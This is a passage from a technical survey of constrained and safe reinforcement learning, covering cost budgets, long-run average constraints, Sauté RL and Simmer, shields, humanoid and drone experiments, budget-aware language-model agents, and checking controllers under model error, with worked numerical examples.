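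For a single budget, McMahan later avoided the choice between exceeding the budget and possibly losing a lot of reward. The method finds the lowest cost for each reward instead of the highest reward for each cost. In the example, a reward of 10 requires a cost of at least 5 and a reward of 11 requires at least 6, so the highest reward within a budget of 5 is 10. The method then rounds the rewards instead of the costs, so the rounding error affects only the reward. It runs in polynomial time and finds a near-optimal policy that never exceeds the budget.

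### Later work on budgets

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extended the approximation to any fixed number of constraints, which may combine anytime, chance and expectation constraints. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the original limits and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance constraint on total cost, the policy may therefore slightly exceed both the budget and the risk bound. The paper presents this as the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints.

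Expectation constraints require a different augmented state, because costs in one branch of the plan affect how much cost is allowed in the others. The planner therefore chooses a budget for each possible next state along with its action. If its expected budget is 5 and it takes an action that costs 1, the budgets for the next states can average up to 4. With two equally likely next states, it could give each a budget of 4, or give one 8 and the other 0.

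*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) considers several players who each have a budget. Finding any joint policy that keeps everyone within budget is NP-hard, even with one state, two joint actions and two players whose interests are directly opposed. One difficulty is that a player's action may keep that player within budget only if the other player makes a particular choice. The algorithm removes dead ends by applying the procedure for removing unsafe states to the augmented states, which here contain every player's total.

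*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a limit on expected total cost and adds a check on each action before the system carries it out. The action's cost must be below a threshold based on the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the current context. In the three-step example, setting the threshold to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left would rule out the first two options, and the planner would earn 4 instead of 10.

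### Every step or only the end

If costs are never negative, the total cost never falls, so limiting it at the end is the same as limiting it at every step. This equivalence fails when costs can be negative, as when McMahan and Zhu model a refuelling stop as a negative cost and the tank's capacity as the budget.

Suppose a car starts with a full tank of 5 units and has to drive two legs that use 3 units each. If it buys 3 units between the legs, its running totals of net fuel used are 3, 0 and 3. If it buys them after the second leg, the totals are 3, 6 and 3, so it runs out of fuel on the way. A limit of 5 on the final total allows both plans, and only the anytime constraint excludes the second.

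An upper limit alone isn't enough, because a plan could use fuel that doesn't fit in the tank. If the car buys 3 units before setting off and then drives two legs of 4 units each, the totals are −3, 1 and 5. None is above 5, but a tank of 5 units can't supply 8. McMahan and Zhu's exact method also allows a lower limit at each step, so the designer can require the total to stay between 0 and 5. To limit only the final total, the designer can make the earlier limits loose enough to have no effect.

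### Long-run averages

A process that runs forever and has a cost at every step will eventually exhaust any fixed budget, so the designer can limit the average cost per step instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that should minimize its average power use while keeping its average delay below a limit.

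The long-run average payoff of a run is

Avg(ρ) = lim inf (1/n) · (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) as n grows

The limit inferior, or lim inf, is needed because the running average may never settle. Suppose a run alternates between blocks of reward 1 and blocks of reward 0, each twice as long as the one before. Its running average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. The lim inf is 1/3, the lowest level that the running average keeps coming back to.

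No finite stretch of behaviour affects the long-run average. If the first million rewards are 0 and every later reward is 1, the average is still 1, because the million missing from the total, divided by the number of steps, shrinks to zero. Likewise, the mining robot earns its reward of 100 at most once, so its long-run average is 0 under every policy. With discounting, by contrast, any shortfall becomes certain after finitely many steps.

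A running budget can't exactly express the requirement that the long-run average reward be at least t. Let the shortfall after n steps be nt minus the total reward so far. If the shortfall never exceeds some fixed amount B, the average over n steps is at least t − B/n, so the long-run average is at least t. But a run can meet the required average even if its shortfall grows without bound. Suppose the reward is 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 at all other steps. The first n steps contain only about √n zeros, so the long-run average is 1. With t = 1, however, each zero adds 1 to the shortfall, which eventually exceeds any B.

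A ban on states cannot express a minimum long-run average, even if the states record more information. A run breaks such a ban at a particular step. If the planner could still earn a high enough average after that step, the ban excludes runs that meet the requirement. When the planner can always recover in this way, a ban that excludes no acceptable runs must permit every finite sequence of opening steps. It would then also permit a run in which the planner never earns anything.

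A planner can still use a running budget to guarantee an average, although the budget is stricter than necessary. When the states are visible, some policy based only on the current state guarantees the highest possible worst-case average. If that average is at least t, every loop that a run can follow under this policy must average at least t, because a run could repeat a worse loop forever. Loops therefore never add to the total shortfall below t. Without loops, a path through a model with n states has at most n − 1 steps, so the shortfall can't exceed n − 1 times the largest shortfall possible in one step. A large enough budget therefore permits at least one policy that guarantees the average, but may exclude others with a higher expected average.

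### Why a discounted limit is not enough

Yu and colleagues warn that a limit on discounted cost may not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a run costs nothing for 50 steps and 1 at every later step. Its discounted cost is 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, but its long-run average cost is 1. A limit on the average may not enforce the same limit on discounted cost either, since a run that costs 1 for the first 50 steps and nothing afterwards has a discounted cost of about 9.95 and a long-run average of 0.

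The discounted limit does imply an average limit if it applies afresh from every step. Let Dᵢ be the discounted cost from step i onwards, in the units of that step. Then cᵢ = Dᵢ − γDᵢ₊₁. Adding up these equations for n steps gives

c₀ + … + cₙ₋₁ = D₀ − γDₙ + (1 − γ)(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)

If every Dᵢ is at most L, the long-run average is at most (1 − γ)L, because the first two terms approach zero when divided by n as n grows. With γ = 0.9, keeping the discounted cost from every step at or below 5 guarantees a long-run average of at most 0.5. The run that costs nothing for 50 steps would break the limit of 5, because its discounted cost from step 50 onwards is 10.

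### A guaranteed average and a good expected one

In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) look for finite-memory policies that combine a guaranteed average payoff on every run with a high expected average. They assume that the planner can see the state. Four years later, Chatterjee and colleagues combined the same two goals for discounted payoffs with hidden states.

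A machine has two modes. The slow mode always earns 1, while the fast mode earns 5 or loses 1 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 2. The long-run average must be above 0 on every run. Always using the fast mode gives the best expected average but violates this requirement, because the machine could lose 1 at every step, even though that run has probability zero. Always using the slow mode satisfies the requirement but averages only 1.

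Bruyère and colleagues' solution alternates between two phases:

1. Use the policy with the best expected average for K steps, and add up the rewards.
2. If the sum is above zero, repeat the first phase. Otherwise, use the policy with the best worst case for L steps to repair the loss, and then return to the first phase.

The fast mode can lose at most K in K steps, so L = K + 1 slow steps are enough to make the sum positive. The expected average is the expected reward of one round, including any repair, divided by its expected length:

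| Fast steps, K | Repair steps, L | Probability of a repair | Guaranteed average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1/3 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 7 | 10.9% | 1/13 | 1.89 |
| 12 | 13 | 1.9% | 1/25 | 1.98 |

Longer fast phases need longer repairs, but the probability of a repair shrinks much faster than its length grows. The expected average therefore approaches 2, while the guaranteed average stays above 0. No finite K gives an expected average of 2, since a repair is always possible. Bruyère and colleagues show that there may be no best finite-memory policy, because more memory can keep improving the average. Policies with unlimited memory can do strictly better.

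Each of these policies also stays within a running budget. The total reward never falls below −K, because it is higher at the end of every round than at the start. A designer who can tolerate a larger temporary loss can therefore get a higher expected average.

In a larger model, a run eventually settles, with probability one, in a group of states that the planner can stay in forever and move around freely. The average depends only on what happens there. Bruyère and colleagues first remove every state from which the planner can't guarantee the required average, then look for groups in which it can guarantee that average without leaving. The planner may have to leave other groups even if their expected average is higher. The final policy heads for the best suitable group and alternates between the two phases there. If it hasn't arrived after a set number of steps, it switches permanently to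 the policy with the best worst case.

The combined problem is in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP, as is the problem of guaranteeing the average alone. Every yes or no answer to a problem in this class has a proof that a computer can check quickly, but nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for the combined problem when the paper appeared.

Bruyère and colleagues also study undiscounted totals, using the example of a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and wants the shortest expected journey. The car averages 33 minutes but may take more than an hour, while the bicycle averages 45 and always meets the limit. The best plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This plan takes at most 58 minutes and averages about 37. The commuter has to count the delays, just as a planner with an anytime budget has to remember its costs. For this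 problem, finite memory is always enough for an optimal policy, but finding one is NP-hard.

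## Learning a constrained policy when the model is unknown

A planner needs a list of every possible transition to work out in advance which actions are allowed. A reinforcement learning system often starts without this list and has to discover what its actions do by trying them. It can estimate from experience how likely a bad outcome is, but it cannot establish that the outcome is impossible.

Suppose a boat has entered the fast water 300 times and returned safely each time. If the risk were 1% per trip, the probability of 300 safe trips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true risk is probably below 1%. But building a shield requires knowing whether the risk is zero, and no number of safe trips can establish that.

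A system that trains in a simulator can crash thousands of times without harm, so only the finished policy has to be safe. If it trains on a real machine, the system has to limit violations both during training and after it, and a method that prevents one kind may do nothing to prevent the other.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found a way to train a policy under a limit on total cost with ordinary learning algorithms. The name comes from "safety augmented". The system has a safety budget d and tries to minimise a separate task cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The method has four steps:

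1. Add the remaining budget η to the state, starting with η₀ = d.
2. After each step, observe the safety cost, subtract it from η and divide by γ, as in Wachi and colleagues' lemma.
3. While η is at least zero, charge the ordinary task cost. Once η is negative, charge a penalty n at every step instead.
4. Train a policy on this modified task with any standard algorithm.

The update requires no model, because the system only subtracts costs that it has already observed.

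### What the theorems cover

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, any optimal policy with a finite expected cost also solves the original problem, which is to minimize the expected task cost while staying within the budget with probability one. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected cost. For the remaining policies, the modified and original costs are equal, so the same policy is best in both problems.

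A learning algorithm needs a finite penalty n. Under mild technical conditions, the modified task is then an ordinary MDP, and some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the lowest expected cost rises towards its value for an infinite penalty.

This does not guarantee that the optimal policy is safe for any particular n. In one experiment, n was 200 and the discount factor for the task was 0.99, so the penalties in a run could add up to at most 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the budget would add at most about 0.02 to the expected cost, so the optimal policy would take it if it reduced other expected costs by more than that. The mining robot had the same problem when the penalty for missing its threshold was below 87.5.

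The theorems also apply only to optimal policies, and training a neural network may not find one. For these two reasons, the safety of a trained policy has to be tested by experiment.

### What the trained policies did

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm called Reacher, and wheeled robots that must get past a hazard to reach a goal. In most tests, they trained five policies from different random starting points and ran each one 100 times. They didn't discount the safety costs, so the limit was an anytime constraint.

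When combined with three standard algorithms on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, the method stayed within the budget in every test run. The resulting policies are described as safe with probability one, but the tests can't show that. A policy with a 3% risk of violation per run would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without one.

They also compared the method with two that limit the average cost. Lagrangian TRPO puts a price on safety costs and adjusts it until the average is within the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each change to the policy so that its estimated average cost stays within the limit. These are the safety costs in runs recorded during training:

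| Method | Reacher, budget 10: average | Reacher: 99th percentile | Wheeled robot, budget 20: average | Wheeled robot: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Lagrangian TRPO and CPO kept the average cost within the budget, which is all they are designed to do. With the wheeled robot, however, at least one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more under either method. Sauté TRPO controlled the cost of individual runs far better, and its average return was only slightly lower, at 2.77 compared with 2.96 for Lagrangian TRPO and 2.93 for CPO. The comparison on Reacher is less informative because the Lagrangian methods hadn't converged there.

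Sauté TRPO's results were still not perfect. In the wheeled-robot task, at most about 1% of runs had any safety cost, but the average across all runs was 0.19, so those few runs must have averaged about 19 or more. That is close to the budget, and Sootla and colleagues report that a few runs exceeded it.

A larger penalty didn't solve this problem. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more. Average task performance was 84.0 with n = 1,000 and 76.4 with n = 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute these results to numerical problems in training, since the ordinary task costs were at most 1 in size. In practice, a designer can't get arbitrarily close to the theorem's infinite penalty just by increasing n.

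Policies without the remaining budget in their state performed much worse on the double pendulum. They left part of the budget unused, apparently because their actions couldn't depend on how much had already been used. Including the remaining budget also helps a policy work with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues drew a new budget between 5 and 100 at random for each training run, and the resulting policies worked well when later tested with budgets of 40 and 80.

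### Reducing violations during training

Sauté RL doesn't limit violations during training, because the system learns about the penalty by exceeding its safety budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced Simmer in a follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. Simmer starts with a small budget and gradually raises it to the intended one. They had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety costs early in training.

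One version of Simmer follows a planned schedule but adjusts it after each round of training. Let e be the scheduled budget minus the highest cost of any run in the latest round. The budget then changes by

Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · (the sum of recent values of e)

up to a maximum change per round, where Kₚ and Kᵢ are constants. If costs are below the schedule, the budget rises, and if they are above it, the budget falls.

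The other version learns when to lower, keep or raise the budget. Suppose the current budget is 20 and the most expensive run cost 26. Lowering the budget then earns a reward of 2, while keeping or raising it earns −1. If the most expensive run had cost 12, raising the budget would earn 2. This version needs less planning, but the version with a schedule did better in the experiments.

On the pendulum, where the limit applied to every run, both versions led to fewer violations than training with a fixed budget did. There was still an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues see no way to prevent without further assumptions about the environment. They give no provable safety guarantee.

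They also tested a fixed schedule on six harder robot tasks with a limit of 25 on the average cost, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than with the same algorithm without Simmer. Much of this reduction probably comes directly from the schedule. If each of the four budgets applies for the same length of time, their average is 17.5, which is 30% below 25. The effect on the finished policies' average return was mixed. It fell from 27.5 to 24.0 in one task and rose from 6.7 to 8.0 in another.

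Learning from recorded runs avoids new violations during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses such data to estimate, for each state and remaining budget, whether the budget is enough to finish the task safely. The system then rejects actions that fail this test, and those that remain are a learned approximation of the allowed actions. The estimates may be wrong in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

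### Controlling the total violation while learning

Some systems have no separate training phase. A wireless transmitter that learns while it operates never starts over, so its early mistakes count as much as later ones. Yu and colleagues designed their long-run-average method for such systems. They assume that the rewards and costs are known but the transition probabilities are not.

Let g(s, a), between −1 and 1, measure how far a step is on the right side of the limit. A positive value is a surplus, a negative value is a violation, and the long-run average must be at least zero. As in Sauté RL, the system adds a running total to its state:

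z₀ = 0, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ − g(sᵢ, aᵢ)

A positive z means that violations have outweighed surpluses so far. Instead of an infinite penalty, the system uses the modified reward

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the next total. The function Φ is zero when z is negative and Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W. Above W, it is a straight line with slope Λ.

Suppose Λ = 4 and W = 100. The penalty for a violation of 1 is 0.02 when z is 0, about 2 when z is 50, and 4 when z is above 100. The penalty increases as violations build up, but it never exceeds 4 in a single step. Yu and colleagues need this bound because very large penalties would make the effects of estimation errors hard to control.

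Summing the modified rewards over T steps cancels all the intermediate values of Φ and leaves the total ordinary reward minus Φ of the final z. Yu and colleagues set Λ to 2/κ, where κ is an average surplus that some policy can achieve. They show that, over the long run, each unit of violation can increase the reward by at most about 1/κ, so letting violations build up is not worthwhile.

The system estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happens after each action, and favours actions it has rarely tried. Including z in the state adds nothing to learn, because the effect of each action on z is already known.

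With high probability, the total violation after T steps and the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit are both at most proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per step therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so taking 100 times as many steps makes it about 10 times smaller. Earlier methods for this setting had bounds that grew at least like T^(2/3) or required calculations with no known efficient algorithm.

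Unlike Sauté RL's theorems, this guarantee covers the learning period, but it bounds a total in which surpluses cancel violations. A system could violate the constraint by 1 at each of 1,000 consecutive steps, make up for it over the next 1,000, and end with a total violation of zero. If each violation harmed someone, the later surplus would not undo the harm. The bound also grows without limit as T increases, so it can't guarantee that a run stays within a fixed budget, and it holds only with high probability.

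The bound also has large constants, including a factor of S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 10 states and 3 actions, this factor alone is 300. Since 300√T is less than T only when T is above 90,000, the bound is not useful until then.

Yu and colleagues ran ten simulations of 32,000 steps each on a small model in which the highest-reward actions broke the limit. The accumulated violation grew more slowly than the number of steps under their method, but in proportion to it under two of the earlier methods, whose average violation per step therefore did not shrink.

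### Humanoid and aerial robots

The new work by Mestres and colleagues returns to forbidden states. They want a robot to stay inside a safe set for a whole run with at least a stated probability. Their method checks each change to the policy during training instead of each action. Let V be the probability of leaving the safe set minus the permitted risk, so that a policy meets the constraint when V is at most zero. Each update works as follows:

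1. Run the current policy in many parallel simulations. Estimate V and its gradient ∇V, which shows how V changes with the policy's parameters.
2. Calculate the change ξ that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, would make to the parameters.
3. Accept this change if αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0, where α and β are positive constants.
4. Otherwise, use the closest change that satisfies the inequality.

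If the policy is well within the safety limit, the inequality allows the risk to rise a little. The allowed increase shrinks as V approaches zero, and if V is already positive, the risk must fall.

With exact estimates and small enough steps, training that starts from a safe policy produces only safe policies. With imperfect estimates, Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V exceeds zero by at most a margin that depends on the estimation errors. The designer can tighten the constraint by this margin to compensate. A safe policy here is one that keeps the risk within the limit, so individual training runs may still leave the safe set.

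They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, with runs of ten seconds:

| Task | Main safety condition | Target risk per run | Simulated steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, with limited tilt | 10% | About 520 million |
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% | About 590 million |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | About 790 million |
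| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 5% | About 790 million |

In simulation, the method produced far fewer runs with a violation than ordinary PPO and earned similar rewards. In the squatting task, it was safer than Lagrangian PPO and both safer and more successful than CPO. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied greatly between tasks.

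Mestres and colleagues then ran the policies on the real robots without further training. They had prepared for this by varying conditions such as friction and sensor errors in the simulations. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues present the hardware tests as demonstrations and give no success rates, so the tests show that the policies can work on real robots but not how reliably.

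The target risks in the table are not guarantees either. Training on the risk directly tended to stall, possibly because each run gives only one yes-or-no result. Mestres and colleagues therefore limited a discounted sum over steps, in which each unsafe step counts as almost 1 and each safe step as slightly less than zero. Discounting weakens the resulting guarantee, especially in longer runs. For the humanoid, which makes 500 decisions per run, a discount factor of 0.99 and a target of 10% give a risk bound of about 300% under their formula, which any policy satisfies.

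The theorem about training also requires far more data than the experiment used. The required number of simulated runs per update grows with the number of parameters in the policy, and the squatting policy has more than 160,000. Even if every estimate lies between −1 and 1, limiting errors to 0.1 with a 1% chance of failure per update would require over 500 million runs. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the theorem's conditions, so the evidence for the robots' safety comes from their observed behaviour rather than the proof.

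### Budgets for language-model agents

Language-model agents also have budgets for a whole task, such as a maximum number of tool calls. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to work within such budgets. They limited generated text, tool calls or turns on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete requests by writing code over several turns. They also tested turn limits in a simple grid world.

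At every turn, the agent sees its total budget and what remains of it, as in Sauté RL. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of rewarding it, including these four:

| Rule | Reward if the agent overspends |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | The run stops at the budget |
| Zero reward | 0, even if the agent completes the task |
| Fixed penalty | −1, even if the agent completes the task |
| Two-part penalty | The task reward minus up to 0.5 for overspending at all and up to 0.5 for the amount |

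Otherwise, the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. Under the zero-reward rule, an agent that is going to fail has no reason to stop before it exceeds the budget, whereas the fixed penalty gives it one. Exceeding the budget in training does little harm here and can even help, because the agent may still learn from such a run how to complete the task.

Agents that Lamb and colleagues trained with penalties for overspending completed clearly more tasks within budget than untrained models or models trained only to complete tasks. The improvement extended to budgets that weren't used in training. The fixed penalty generally led to the fewest overruns. A penalty that grows smoothly with the amount of overspending most often gave the highest success rate for a particular budget, and the two-part penalty came closest to the best result on average. None of these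 rewards guarantees that an agent will stay within its budget on every run.

A separate program can strictly enforce a spending limit if it knows the price of each tool call in advance. It needs no model of what the calls will return, since it can block any call that costs more than the agent has left. But blocking calls this way could still leave the agent with no money halfway through a task. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a forecast of the agent's remaining spending. The forecast counts a call that costs $2 and succeeds half the time as $4, on the assumption that the agent will repeat it until it works. If the forecast exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the next call and shows the agent which planned calls would have cost too much, so it can look for a cheaper plan.

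## Matching the method to the constraint and checking the result

In the table, "both" means that a method can handle forbidden states and, if the state includes a running total, a limit on a run's payoff or cost.

| Method | Constraint | Horizon | Strength of guarantee | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unsafe states; shields | Both | Finite or infinite | Every run | Possible transitions |
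| RAO* | Both | Finite | Stated risk, if the search finishes | All probabilities |
| Vulcan | Both | Finite | Stated risk | All probabilities; visible states |
| RAlph | Both | Infinite | Stated risk, without proof | A model to simulate; visible states |
| CPLUS | Both | Infinite | Stated risk, checked | All probabilities |
| Comparator automata | Payoff only | Infinite | Every run | Possible transitions; 1/γ an integer |
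| G-POMCP | Payoff only | Infinite | Every run | Possible transitions; visible rewards |
| RAMCP | Payoff only | Finite, or infinite with a small error | Stated risk | All probabilities; visible rewards |
| McMahan and Zhu's exact method | Both | Finite | Probability one | Possible transitions and costs; visible states |
| Sauté RL | Both | Finite or infinite | Probability one only with an infinite penalty | No model; observed costs |
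| Bruyère and colleagues' two phases | Long-run average only | Infinite | Every run | All probabilities; visible states |
| Yu and colleagues' method | Long-run average only | Infinite | Bounded total violation, with high probability | Rewards and costs |
| Mestres and colleagues' method | Both | Finite | Stated risk, proved only with enough data | A simulator |

In principle, the methods for forbidden states can also handle other constraints. In practice, whether such a method can handle a payoff threshold depends on the number of augmented states. Translating between forbidden states and running costs is easier. As McMahan and Zhu point out, avoiding dangerous states is the special case in which entering one costs 1 and the budget is 0.

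A ban can also be written as a payoff threshold. If each violation gets a reward of −1, as in CPLUS, a run has a payoff of at least 0 exactly when it never enters a forbidden state. G-POMCP and RAMCP are marked "payoff only" because they use the same rewards for the threshold and the average. They would need a second set of rewards to enforce a ban this way. Even then, RAMCP would miss late violations, because with γ = 0.95, entering a forbidden state at step 200 lowers the payoff by only about 0.00004, which is less than any practical error margin.

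### Checking a finished controller

A controller with finite memory can be checked exactly, whatever method produced it. To check it, the designer combines it with the model to form a Markov chain in which each state pairs a model state with a memory state, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in CPLUS. Each pair includes the true state of the process, so the check is no harder when the controller can't observe that state.

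Suppose the survey boat keeps making trips from the calm water into the fast water until it has been in the rapids once, and then stays in the calm water for good. The controller has to remember only whether it has been in the rapids. Let p, q and u be the probabilities of ever going over the waterfall from the calm water, the fast water and the rapids, before the boat has left the rapids for the first time. Then

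p = q

q = 0.9p + 0.1u

u = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0

The last line holds because the boat is safe once it has returned from the rapids. Substituting gives p = 0.9p + 0.05, so p = 0.5. This controller therefore has a 50% risk, compared with 5% for a single trip.

The equations alone don't always determine the zero in the last line. If a boat holds its position forever, its risk at the next step equals its risk at this one, so any value satisfies the equation. The program must therefore first find all pairs from which the process can't reach a forbidden state and set their risk to zero. To check a guarantee that must hold on every run, it only needs to confirm that the starting pair is one of them.

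For a payoff threshold, the check calculates the worst payoff w from each pair:

w = min over possible next pairs of [ reward + γw′ ]

Here w′ is the worst payoff from the next pair. Take the mining robot that tries the safe mode up to twice and then senses the ore type, with a threshold of 5. Working backwards gives:

| Situation | Worst payoff from there |
|---|---|
| Ore mined | 100 |
| Ore of known type | 50 |
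| Two failed attempts, about to sense | 25 |
| One failed attempt, about to try again | The smaller of 50 and 12.5, so 12.5 |
| Start | The smaller of 50 and 6.25, so 6.25 |

The controller meets the threshold. With a third attempt, the worst payoff would be 3.125 and the check would fail. A controller that repeats the safe mode until it works has a loop, so its starting value satisfies w = min(50, w/2). The only solution is 0, the payoff if every attempt fails.

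Hidden rewards don't complicate this check either. In the earlier example where the planner can't tell two situations apart, the step-by-step calculation on belief supports gave a guaranteed value of 0, although every run had a return of 1. Once the actions are fixed, the check follows each situation separately and gives the correct value of 1. When rewards are hidden, the target discounted-sum problem makes it hard to find the best guarantee, but it doesn't make it hard to check a given finite controller.

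G-POMCP doesn't produce a finite controller in advance, but a designer can check the values it relies on. Suppose a table claims that the planner can guarantee Ψ(B) from each belief support B. The claims are all correct if, for every B,

Ψ(B) ≤ max over a of min over o of [ r(B, a) + γΨ(B′) ]

Each claimed value then rests on an action and on the claimed values of the next supports. Following these actions pushes the reliance on further claims into the future, and discounting shrinks it to zero. One pass through the table is enough to check it, however the values were calculated. If every action gives −1 and γ = 1/2, a table that lists −1 throughout fails, because −1 − 0.5 is less than −1. The correct value of −2 passes.

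*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for forbidden states. Its table lists an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk for each state. The bound must be 1 in a forbidden state. In any other state, at least one action must lead to next states whose average bound is no higher than the current state's bound.

### What sampled runs can show

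Some controllers, such as a neural network or a planner that runs a new search before each decision, are too large to combine with a model, so the designer can only run them many times. By the same calculation as for the boat's 300 safe trips, 1,000 independent runs without a violation show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. For n such runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation.

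Safe sampled runs cannot guarantee that every run will be safe, however many there are, because the upper limit they place on the probability of a violation never reaches zero. Sampled runs are also finite, so they can miss violations that would occur later. Suppose a controller has a one-in-a-million risk of entering a forbidden state at each step. A test of 1,000 runs of 100 steps has a 90% chance of containing no violation, but if the controller operates forever, it will enter a forbidden state with probability one. Discounted payoffs are easier to test with finite runs, because rewards after the last simulated step can change the result by at most a known amount.

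The true risk also remains uncertain when some runs violate the constraint. A policy with a true risk of 5% has about an 8% chance of producing 40 or fewer violations in 1,000 runs, so a count of 40 isn't quite enough to show that a 5% bound holds. In the RAMCP experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 runs for each risk bound. At a true risk of 41%, the observed rate would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, so an observed rate slightly above the stated risk would not contradict their theorem.

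### When the model is wrong

Exact checks and simulated runs both depend on the model. A guarantee on every run depends only on whether the model lists every possible transition, so it still holds if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the mining robot's safe mode works with probability 0.3 instead of the modelled 0.6. The policy that tries it up to twice still earns at least 6.25 on every run, as Chatterjee and colleagues' result on worst-case payoffs implies. But its average falls from 37 to about 23.3, less than the 25 the robot would earn by sensing at once.

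Suppose instead that the sensor reports the wrong type once in a thousand times, and the model leaves this out. The robot may then use the wrong mode and earn nothing, so the guarantee no longer holds. The modeling error becomes visible when the robot observes something impossible under the model, which leaves the belief support empty. A planner should treat an empty support as a sign that the model is wrong. In this case the sign comes too late, because the false reading looks normal and the contradiction appears only when the mining fails.

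Chance constraints depend on the probabilities as well. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, compared models that have the same possible transitions but different probabilities. His results cover a broad class of requirements on infinite runs, including bans on states. If no probability differs by more than ε, the smallest positive probability is η and there are n states, the best achievable probability of success differs by at most

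(1 + ε/η)²ⁿ − 1

The same bound applies to a finished controller, with n as the number of pairs in the combined chain. A controller that sends the boat on exactly one trip gives a chain with five pairs and a smallest probability of 0.1. If the probabilities may be wrong by 0.001, the bound is about 10 percentage points. The actual effect is far smaller. If the probabilities of reaching the rapids and then the waterfall are each 0.001 higher, the risk rises only from 5% to 5.06%. But Chatterjee gives examples in which the difference grows in proportion to both n and ε, so no bound for all models can avoid this growth.

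The bound no longer holds if one model is missing a transition. In Chatterjee's example, a process stays in its first state forever according to one model, but moves to a second state with probability ε at each step according to another. The probability of reaching the second state is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, however small ε is. If the second state is forbidden, a plan that looks perfectly safe in the first model is certain to violate the constraint eventually if the second model is correct.

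With a finite horizon, an unlikely transition missing from the model affects a chance constraint less than it affects a guarantee on every run. If the transition has a probability of at most ε at each step, it occurs within H steps with probability at most Hε. For a probability of one in a million and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.1%. A designer can add the bound to the calculated risk for a chance constraint, but not for a guarantee on every run, which permits no risk.

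A policy chosen for a slightly wrong model may also not be the best one for the true model. Chatterjee proves that an optimal policy that depends only on the current state stays close to optimal if the errors are small enough and no transition is missing. The result also covers turn-based two-player games. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a similar question as open for more general two-player games. The best achievable values in these games are known to converge, but it is not known whether one nearly optimal strategy works for all nearby models.

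### Using ranges instead of estimates

A designer who has to estimate probabilities from data can plan for a range of possible values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample transitions to build a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. They then assume that an opponent chooses the probabilities from this set. At each step, the learning system chooses an action and divides its current risk allowance among the possible next states. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these new allowances does not exceed the current allowance, even under the worst probabilities in the set. Each new allowance must also be at least as large as the upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state.

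Suppose the boat is in the fast water with a risk allowance of 5%, and the proposed action is to head back. The boat needs an allowance of 50% if it drifts into the rapids and none if it reaches the calm water, where the plan is to stay. If the probability of drifting into the rapids is exactly 0.1, the average allowance needed is 5% and the shield accepts the action. If the probability is known from the data only to lie between 0.08 and 0.12, the highest possible average is 6% and the shield rejects the action. A shield that used the estimate of 0.1 would accept the action even if the true risk were 6%.

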